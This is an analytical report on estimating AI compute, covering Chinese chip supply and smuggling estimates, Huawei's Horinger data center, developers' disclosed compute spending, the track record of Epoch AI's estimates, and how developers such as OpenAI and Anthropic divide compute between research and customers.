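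Analysts disagree about the number and type of chips Huawei makes. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Huawei had stockpiled foreign logic dies and memory, and the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

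Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is the most detailed. Epoch estimates 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs, which equal 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's mix of the two chips comes to only about 390,000 H100e, given that a 910C has more than twice the computing power of a 910B.

For 2026, Epoch AI counts the memory available to Huawei and works out how many chips it could supply:

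- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful type of memory
- 430,000 910Cs, from stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, from Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 more 950DTs, from smuggled memory

The total is 1.5 million chips, the same number that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. They equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Huawei will find it hard to supply as many 910Cs again if, as Epoch AI assumes, it uses up its stockpile this year.

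Cambricon is much smaller but better documented because it is a listed company. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centers, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. At 0.26 H100e each, they provide about 29,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also counts chips from Alibaba, Baidu and others, but Huawei makes up more than three-quarters of its total for Chinese chips.

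### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China. Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Most of that total comes from two cases. Prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

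Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other smugglers have surely escaped notice. Suppose 150,000 H100e, half of the alleged total, reached China. The true total would then be 1.5 million if investigators detect 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and its median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e.

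The second method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Values near the middle, such as 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for smuggling that bypasses these vendors. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together.

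Earlier estimates overlap with these. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 isn't very stable, since its median rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after a single indictment in the Supermicro case became public.

Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Some of these chips may already be included in the known cases, so adding them to the total could count them twice. C4ADS (2026), a research group that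 traces illicit trade, also found diverted chips in government records and trade data. It searched only six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the amount of diversion.

### Capacity rented abroad

US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance are among those training their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

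ChinaTalk adds up known projects and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. The resulting estimate, about a million H100e, is the least certain of ChinaTalk's four. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper limit of about 9 million H100e, the share of the 20 million sold worldwide that is available to rent. This limit is five times the top of ChinaTalk's range, so it hardly narrows the estimate.

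Reports of individual deals can overstate how much computing power is in operation. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes a fleet of about 90,000 H100e. But Aolani, the cloud company that was to buy the chips, said it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the reported $2.5 billion.

Chinese companies can use this capacity to run a whole training job inside one foreign data center, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use it for large training runs because data takes too long to travel between China and the overseas sites, but this is unconvincing if the whole job runs in one place. A reader of ChinaTalk suggested that China's limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle.

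### Huawei's data center at Horinger

The best-documented large AI site in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses high-resolution satellite images to estimate its capacity. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed for training and running large models. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips.

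That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. From their cooling equipment, the researchers estimated 286 MW of IT power. Vapor above a cooling tower suggested that one building was running. In other images, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when an object moves while the satellite records different colors. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, the researchers relied on a local government notice that the building had passed a completion step in September, and allowed three months to install the servers.

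Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's growth:

| Building | In operation | Site total, H100e | Site total, IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| West 1 | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| South 4 | May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| South 5 | August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| West 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| South 6 | Early 2028 (estimate) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The first four buildings total 216 MW in the table, not 286 MW, because Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use. This is the reported rate for the whole Horinger development area, so the rate in Huawei's AI buildings could be higher or lower.

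Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building used from Huawei's estimated sales four months before it opened. They estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation, a total of 81,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If these estimates are right, Horinger had received about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of its main sites. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu.

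Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Even the top of Horinger's interval would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Part of the gap comes from size, since Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much power in Epoch AI's earlier figures. The rest comes from chip efficiency, since Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. With Horinger's chips, China would therefore need about two and a half times as much electricity to match an American site like Colossus 2.

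The gap in computing power between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

### What MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed

Two Chinese developers have published what they spend on compute. MiniMax and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took these figures from their listing documents:

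| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |

At $2 an hour, MiniMax's research spending would be enough to rent an average of about 11,000 H100e, and Zhipu's about 21,000. OpenAI had about 900,000 for research at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined.

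Published readings of these documents differ somewhat. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives nearly the same amount for MiniMax, $141 million, but for four quarters instead of three, which would lower MiniMax's average to 8,000 H100e. For Zhipu, it gives $216 million over the four quarters to June 2025. That would leave $33 million for the second half of 2024 if the $183 million for the first half of 2025 is right. China Innovation Watch puts Zhipu's compute spending in the first half of 2025 at 1.145 billion yuan, or about $159 million. These differences matter little for a comparison with OpenAI.

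MiniMax's cloud bill should cover all of its research, because it has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Zhipu owns and leases some equipment, and Denain and Wu note that its disclosed figure leaves this out.

Both companies may soon disclose more. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu plans to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in a second listing in Shanghai, and that MiniMax is considering one too. Zhipu's listed company, Knowledge Atlas, has said it has been short of computing power since February 2026. If it spent the full $2.2 billion on renting chips, it could rent about 125,000 H100e for a year at $2 an hour each, so its 2025 figures may soon be badly out of date.

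### Errors in each direction

Counting only chips inside China can easily underestimate a Chinese developer's compute. By ChinaTalk's figures, it would miss more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies use, and probably a larger share for ByteDance. Measuring H20s in H100e can also undervalue them. ChinaTalk argues that the H20's unusually fast memory may make it better than an H100 at running finished models.

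For a site with Huawei chips, the bigger risk is overestimating its compute. An analyst who measured Horinger's 170 MW correctly but assumed it held GB200s would get 206,000 H100e instead of 81,000. Even the lower number may be too high, because it is based on the chips' official specifications. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further short of their specifications in practice than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. Smuggled Nvidia chips may also be less useful than their specifications suggest, since Nvidia won't service them.

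Developers' plans and claims need to be checked against chip supply. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is only about 80,000 H100e, but it is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have them all soon. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. These would be equal to about 38,000 H100e if they were 910Cs, but only 17,000 if they were 910Bs.

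Estimators can also count the same chips twice. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers. Estimators would double-count the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, if they treated all 136,000 as capacity for rent in Southeast Asia and also added the missing ones to the smuggled total.

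## How accurate the estimates have been

Companies occasionally publish a number that outsiders had already estimated, so the error can be measured. Only a few estimates have been checked this way. For the rest, estimators can compare two methods that use different evidence, or look at how much they have revised their own figures as they learned more.

### Chip counts

In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The Blackwell error matters more because each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e. In total the model gives 10.7 million H100e, 7% less than the 11.6 million that Huang's figures give.

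Rounding could explain the Hopper error, but not all of the Blackwell error. Huang said six million Blackwells, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. The lowest number that rounds to six million is 5.5 million, or 2.75 million chips, which is 8% more than the model's estimate.

Epoch AI may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion from Nvidia's accounts. Moving $18 billion of that to Blackwell, at $40,000 per chip, would raise the Blackwell count to 3 million and lower the Hopper count to about 3.7 million, which still rounds to 4 million. However, Nvidia's executives were fairly specific about how revenue divided between the two generations. The assumed average Blackwell price could also be too high, because chips sold outside GB200 systems are cheaper. A price 15% lower would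 raise the Blackwell count to 3 million without moving any revenue.

The Hopper count isn't an independent test of the method. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its program use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the number of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and in the end the total barely changed. The Blackwell error is a better guide to how well the method works when the true number is unknown.

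The largest known error was for Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI's first estimate, published in January 2026, was 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed a month later. Epoch AI had worked up from the two campuses where it could estimate the number of chips, New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi. Its current version of that calculation starts with 1.03 million chips at the two sites. It assumes that they hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all the Trainium2s Amazon has. With the middle of each range:

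1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 = 1.8 million

The full simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million that barely includes the true figure. If the count for the two campuses is right, they held 74% of all Trainium2s, not the 58% that the middle values imply. The error may therefore have come from guessing how many chips were elsewhere rather than from the satellite work.

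A supply-chain forecast was more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Together, these figures imply just under 1.4 million chips over the two years.

Google has published nothing that could be used to check the TPU estimates, but Epoch AI's January 2026 revision gives an idea of their reliability. It raised the estimate of TPU compute by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025 (interval 3.07 million to 4.55 million). Undoing the 36% increase gives about 2.7 million, which is below the bottom of that interval. An interval covers only the errors its author has considered, and Epoch AI had apparently not allowed for factories switching so quickly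 between TPU models.

The same kind of error occurs in estimates for single sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026 the estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its power changed only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that the site held about 101,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now lists a mix of three types of Huawei chip and Nvidia's much slower H20.

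### Predicted dates

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Its later records give IT power, which the table converts to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites, 1.4 for Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building for Abilene.

| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Later estimates of facility power | Delay |
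|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 750 MW in December 2025, 1,090 MW in late March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 690 MW in early April, 1,320 MW in mid-June | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft), now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | 760 MW in the latest data | Not reached |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 810 MW in the latest data | Not reached |
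| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 880 MW in September, 1,180 MW in November | 4 months |

All five predictions were too early. The choice of PUE doesn't explain why two sites haven't reached 1 GW, since even a PUE of 1.4 would put Fairwater Atlanta at 890 MW and Prometheus at 950 MW.

A delay of a few months can cause a large error in an estimate for a particular day. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were predicted to have at least 2 GW between them on March 1, 2026, but later records show about 1.1 GW.

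Part of the problem was probably Epoch AI's default assumption that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless its power or cooling equipment is late. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows that Building 11 had its roof in May 2025 but didn't count as operational until late December, more than seven months later. For Buildings 17 and 18, Epoch AI added four months to the usual five.

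The mistake at Prometheus was partly about size. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent-like building from the site after an industry expert said it had misidentified them. This cut the projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Estimates of the compute already running there have also been unstable. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100e running in late May. A later list of the five largest sites left Prometheus out, although the fifth site had only 637,000. The newest list puts Prometheus at 770,000.

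The predictions of size were better for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected it to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and the newest estimate is 1.475 million. Other outsiders were further off on the date. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Colossus 2 had 200 MW running and could reach a gigawatt in about three months, but it took roughly nine. The 200 MW report may also have been premature, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that in early September the site had enough chillers for 200 MW but its gas turbines were not fully connected. Epoch AI dates the first chips in operation to mid-October.

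Most of these comparisons are between two Epoch AI estimates, because companies rarely announce when a building starts operating. Still, some company statements support the later records. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, close to the roughly 457,000 that would fit in the seven buildings Epoch AI counted as open. At Abilene, Oracle's statement of September 10, 2026 covered only six of the eight buildings, so Epoch AI's November date for passing 1 GW is unconfirmed.

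Public statements about opening dates can also be hard to interpret. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts the first two buildings at Abilene as operational from September 2025, based on the builder's announcement. Epoch AI counted only one of them until December 24 because satellite images still showed trucks and construction equipment at the other. The two trackers' estimates therefore differed by 127,000 H100e for three months.

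The databases can be out of date. Epoch AI didn't add Oracle's statement about Abilene to its dataset until October 28, seven weeks after the call. In mid-October, the dataset would have shown 509,000 H100e for the site, a third less than the 764,000 that Epoch AI now gives for that time.

### Two methods for the same developer

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 using its power method and 1.64 million using its spending method, a difference of only 6%. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, which is 32% more than the power method's 384,000.

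The close match between the two methods' medians for 2025 is partly luck. The top of the spending method's 90% interval is about twice the bottom, so the medians could easily have been much further apart even if both methods were sound.

Applying the spending method to 2024 requires guessing how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year. If spending grew smoothly, the rate would have been about $10 billion a year. That would rent 506,000 H100e at $2.30 an hour, or 384,000 at about $3, the usual price in 2023, which OpenAI may still have been paying under older contracts. The bill could also have included services other than chips, or spending could have stayed lower through 2024 and risen sharply in 2025.

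The power and spending estimates differ more on the growth rate than on the size of today's fleet. The power method implies that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025, and the spending method implies 3.2-fold. Taking the 2024 figure from spending and the 2025 figure from power gives 3.4-fold growth, and the reverse gives 4.3-fold.

For Anthropic the two kinds of evidence are much further apart. At the end of 2025 it had about 75% as much power as OpenAI, according to the memo that OpenAI sent its investors, but its cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations:

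- Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, so the new chips count fully toward year-end power but barely affect the annual bill.
- Anthropic pays less for its chips, because many are Trainiums and TPUs.
- Its chips do fewer calculations per watt than OpenAI's.
- The two sources define power or spending differently.

Differences in efficiency can explain only a little. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic gets about 865 H100 equivalents of compute from each megawatt, close to OpenAI's 890 or so. After accounting for this difference, Anthropic would have 68% of OpenAI's compute.

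Growth late in the year probably explains more. New Carlisle had no working buildings before June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 171,000 H100e came into use there on December 23. That is 14% of Anthropic's fleet, but it would have added only about a week's rent to the 2025 bill.

The rest of the gap could be due to Anthropic paying lower prices. If both companies' spending grew smoothly, Anthropic was paying about $1.04 per H100e-hour at the end of the year, 35% less than OpenAI's $1.60 or so. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. A 35% discount is therefore believable for a fleet of mostly custom chips, provided that Amazon and Google pass on much of the saving. Late growth and cheaper chips together could explain the whole gap, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed, and OpenAI's memo may be wrong.

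Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Trainium chips are also not quite consistent. Its model of the company implies about 820,000 Trainium2s, while its estimates for the two Amazon campuses add up to 1.03 million. If Anthropic is the only user of both campuses, the model assigns too much of the company's electrical power to other chips. Correcting this would lower the estimate of Anthropic's total computing power by about 4%, from 1.19 million to 1.14 million H100e, because the chips are similar in efficiency.

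### How errors multiply

Most estimates multiply several uncertain numbers, and the result is less certain than any of them. Google DeepMind is a good example. Its compute is the number of chips Google owns, times the share that is running, times the share that DeepMind uses:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100e

The uncertainty in each number can be written as a factor. A factor of 1.5 means that the true value has a 90% chance of being between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. The factor is roughly the square root of the top of the interval divided by the bottom:

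| Input | Median | 90% interval | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.17 |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | 1.26 |
| DeepMind's share | 46% | 32–67% | 1.45 |

If all three inputs were at the bottom of their intervals, DeepMind would have 0.75 million H100e. If all were at the top, it would have 3.45 million. Both cases are very unlikely, because independent errors partly cancel. The usual way to combine independent factors is to add the squares of their logarithms:

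combined factor = exp √[(ln 1.17)² + (ln 1.26)² + (ln 1.45)²] = 1.59

Dividing and multiplying 1.58 million by 1.59 gives a range of 0.99 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's simulation gives almost the same result, 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

Because the formula squares the logarithms, the largest error makes up most of the total. DeepMind's share accounts for about 63% of the combined uncertainty and the number of chips for only 12%, so better chip counts would improve estimates for DeepMind very little. Even if Google published exactly how many chips it owned, the range would still be about 1.0 million to 2.4 million. Publishing DeepMind's share instead would narrow the range to 1.2 million to 2.1 million.

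The cancellation depends on the errors being independent. Epoch AI assumes, for example, that its errors for Google's Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs are unrelated, but acknowledges that this is a simplification because a mistake about Google's total purchases could affect both. When errors tend to go in the same direction, the true range is wider than the formula gives.

### Sources that share an origin

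Agreement between two estimates is evidence of accuracy only if they could have disagreed. Suppose three analysts estimate a developer's computing power from different evidence, and each estimate has an uncertainty factor of 1.5. The average of the three has a factor of about 1.26. If two of the analysts had instead copied the third, the average would still have a factor of 1.5, even though three analysts would appear to have confirmed it.

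Estimates are hard to keep independent of one another because a few analysts supply much of the evidence. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis for the price of GB200 racks, the timing of Trainium production, the number of Huawei chips, the price of rented GPUs and the shares of computing power that go to DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory. A mistake by SemiAnalysis could therefore skew several of Epoch AI's estimates, and agreement between the two is often weak evidence that either is right. Similarly, an article that repeats the 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic adds no evidence beyond the OpenAI memo that the figure came from.

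An estimator's own datasets can overlap too. Epoch AI infers the chips at most of Google's sites from its estimates of Google's whole fleet. If it overestimated how many of Google's TPUs were the newest model, its figures for the fleet and for individual sites would both be too high but would still agree with each other.

Colossus 2 offers a better check, because the evidence comes from different equipment. For June 2026, Epoch AI estimated about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling units and about 900 MW from the gas turbines and other power supplies. SpaceX's prospectus implies 946 MW, after an allowance for networking. The three figures are within 11% of one another. Epoch AI probably knew SpaceX's figure when it made its estimates, and this may have influenced its choices. However, a cooling system half that size would have been obvious in the images.

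### The best and worst known quantities

The ranking below takes into account the estimators' stated uncertainty and their record so far. The factors are for 90% intervals. The one for the power of a single site was converted from Epoch AI's 80% interval, which is a factor of 1.4.

| Quantity | Factor | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold | 1.2 | Compute within 7% of Nvidia's figures, Blackwells 15% too low |
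| SpaceXAI's fleet | 1.2 | The prospectus gives most of the chip numbers |
| Chips Google owns | 1.2 | TPU compute revised by 36% |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.3 | Two methods differ by 6% for 2025 and 32% for 2024 |
| Anthropic's fleet | 1.4 | Power and spending disagree |
| IT power of a typical site | 1.5 | Usually close where the cooling is visible |
| DeepMind's and Meta's AI laboratories | 1.6 | Neither parent has disclosed the share |
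| Compute at Huawei's Horinger site | 2.0 | Chip types inferred, a similar site revised by 45% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 2.3 | One indictment moved an estimate for 2025 by 30% |

Forecasts of capacity at a named site are also among the least reliable estimates, because a four-month delay can halve the capacity available on a given day. Forecasts for a whole company are probably more reliable, since the company can use other sites during a delay.

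The stated factors are probably too small for custom chips. The Blackwell error was a factor of 1.18, about in line with Epoch AI's intervals for Nvidia. The TPU revision was a factor of 1.36, and the Trainium2 error was a factor of 1.8. Nvidia's executives regularly tell investors which chips are selling, while Google and Amazon have little reason to do so. Estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could become less accurate as custom chips make up more of their fleets, unless the companies disclose more.

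## Separating research compute from training runs and customer use

Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would not show how much compute it uses for research. A developer with a million H100e that uses 70% of them to serve customers has less compute left for research than one with 500,000 that uses 20%. Outsiders estimate this division mostly from spending. In September 2026, Anthropic published a few percentages of its own.

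### Research, training and inference

The split between training and inference differs from the split between research and customer use because developers also run finished models for their own purposes, such as testing them, writing code or producing training data. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from its scores, and producing the attempts is also inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore count "internal inference" separately from inference for customers. Counting all the inference in SemiAnalysis' breakdown of megawatts as customer use would underestimate research.

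Before the final training run, which produces the released version of a model, developers usually do smaller "derisking runs" to check that their plans will work. They also run many experiments that never lead to a model.

### What OpenAI's spending shows

Epoch AI's first breakdown of OpenAI's compute covered 2024, when the cloud bill included nearly all the compute OpenAI used. Epoch AI took the split between research and other uses from reports of OpenAI's expenses. It then estimated the cost of renting the chips for the final training run of each model that OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025.

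Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million, or 10%, going to final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5 and the rest to scaling experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and other work. An error in the cost of the final runs would change the amount left for other work, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that most of the spending went there. If the final runs had cost three times as much, they would still have been only 30% of research compute. The estimate counts a full-size run as an experiment if OpenAI never released the model.

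The $5 billion was about 74% of OpenAI's $6.8 billion cloud bill for 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI gives a projected figure of about $9 billion for research compute, which is about 55% of that year's $16.3 billion cloud bill. The true share could easily be different, since each $1 billion of error in the projection would change it by about six percentage points.

The listing documents of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu allow the same calculation:

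| Developer and period | Compute spending | Share for research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | 55% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $180 million | 79% |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | $192 million | 95% |

Zhipu had little revenue and so needed little compute for customers. Developers with more customers tend to use a smaller share of their compute for research, even when they spend far more on research in total.

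Applying 55% to OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million H100e gives about 960,000 H100e for research, close to Epoch AI's figure of 900,000. The calculation assumes that a dollar buys as much compute for research as for customers. It also applies the full-year average to the year-end fleet. If OpenAI's customer use grew faster than its research during 2025, the research share in December would have been below 55%.

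The research expense in a company's accounts is not a good measure of its research compute. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its whole cloud bill. If $9 billion of the research expense was for compute, more than half was for staff and other things.

### Estimating customer use from revenue

Public evidence on how Anthropic divides its compute is more limited. Epoch AI uses reports by The Information to separate Anthropic's research compute from its other compute, but can't separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' sales of Claude models accounted for about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and 20% to 25% of its inference revenue. If Anthropic's other sales needed as much compute per dollar of revenue, serving all customers took 40% to 50% of its compute that year.

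When no research budget has leaked, an estimator can start from revenue and the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying for the service itself:

share of compute for customers ≈ revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ total compute spending

Anthropic had $16.286 billion of revenue and $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If its gross margin were 80%, serving customers would have cost $3.3 billion, or 36% of those expenses, leaving 64% for research. If the margin were 60%, serving customers would have cost $6.5 billion, or 73%, leaving 27% for research.

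This method depends on an accurate gross margin. When revenue is almost twice compute spending, an error of a few percentage points in the margin changes the estimate substantially. The formula also tends to overestimate customer use, because the cost of providing the service includes non-compute expenses such as payment processing and customer support. It can still rule out some combinations of figures. At a margin of 40%, the cost of serving customers would have been $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute.

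### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that AI developers could publish: how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the developer allocates its compute. Anthropic published its own results for each on September 17, 2026.

For the third measure, Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, programs that check how people use the models. Anthropic also noted that safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models,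 so the share of compute is a poor measure of overall effort on safety.

Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, which the press has reported in two ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' version seems somewhat more natural, because Anthropic suggested limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require measuring that share.

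The difference matters for estimating how much research AI systems do on their own. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven work used about an eighth of Anthropic's research compute. If IT之家 is right, the share is unknown but can't have been more than half, because 12% of a larger share would exceed the 6% that went to safety in total.

Either way, these are shares of research compute, so we can't tell from them how many chips Anthropic used for research or how it divided its whole fleet between research and customers. If Anthropic had 1.7 million H100e in July and used half for research, safety research would have had about 51,000 H100e and AI-driven research, on EconoTimes' reading, about 102,000. If Anthropic used 70% for research, both figures would be 40% higher.

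One week is also a short time to measure, since a large training run may start or end just outside it. Suppose one run used 30% of Anthropic's research compute that week. If the run had ended a week earlier and its chips had stood idle, the same safety work would have made up 8.6% of research compute instead of 6%. A series of such measurements would be much more informative than one.

### A large fleet does not imply a large training run

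In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a rare disclosure about the size of training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

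backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have taken more.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with what Anthropic's fleet can do. If the estimated 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 all worked on one training run at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take:

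10²⁶ ÷ (1.19 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 106,000 seconds, or about 30 hours

At that rate the fleet could do almost 300 such runs in a year. In practice, no developer would use its whole fleet this way, because the chips are of different types, sit in different places and are partly busy with customers. But a much smaller number of chips would also be enough:

| Chips used | H100e | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
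|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 30 hours |
| Amazon's New Carlisle campus, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 3 days |
| A large cluster | 100,000 | 15 days |
| MiniMax's average research compute in 2025 | 11,000 | 4 months |

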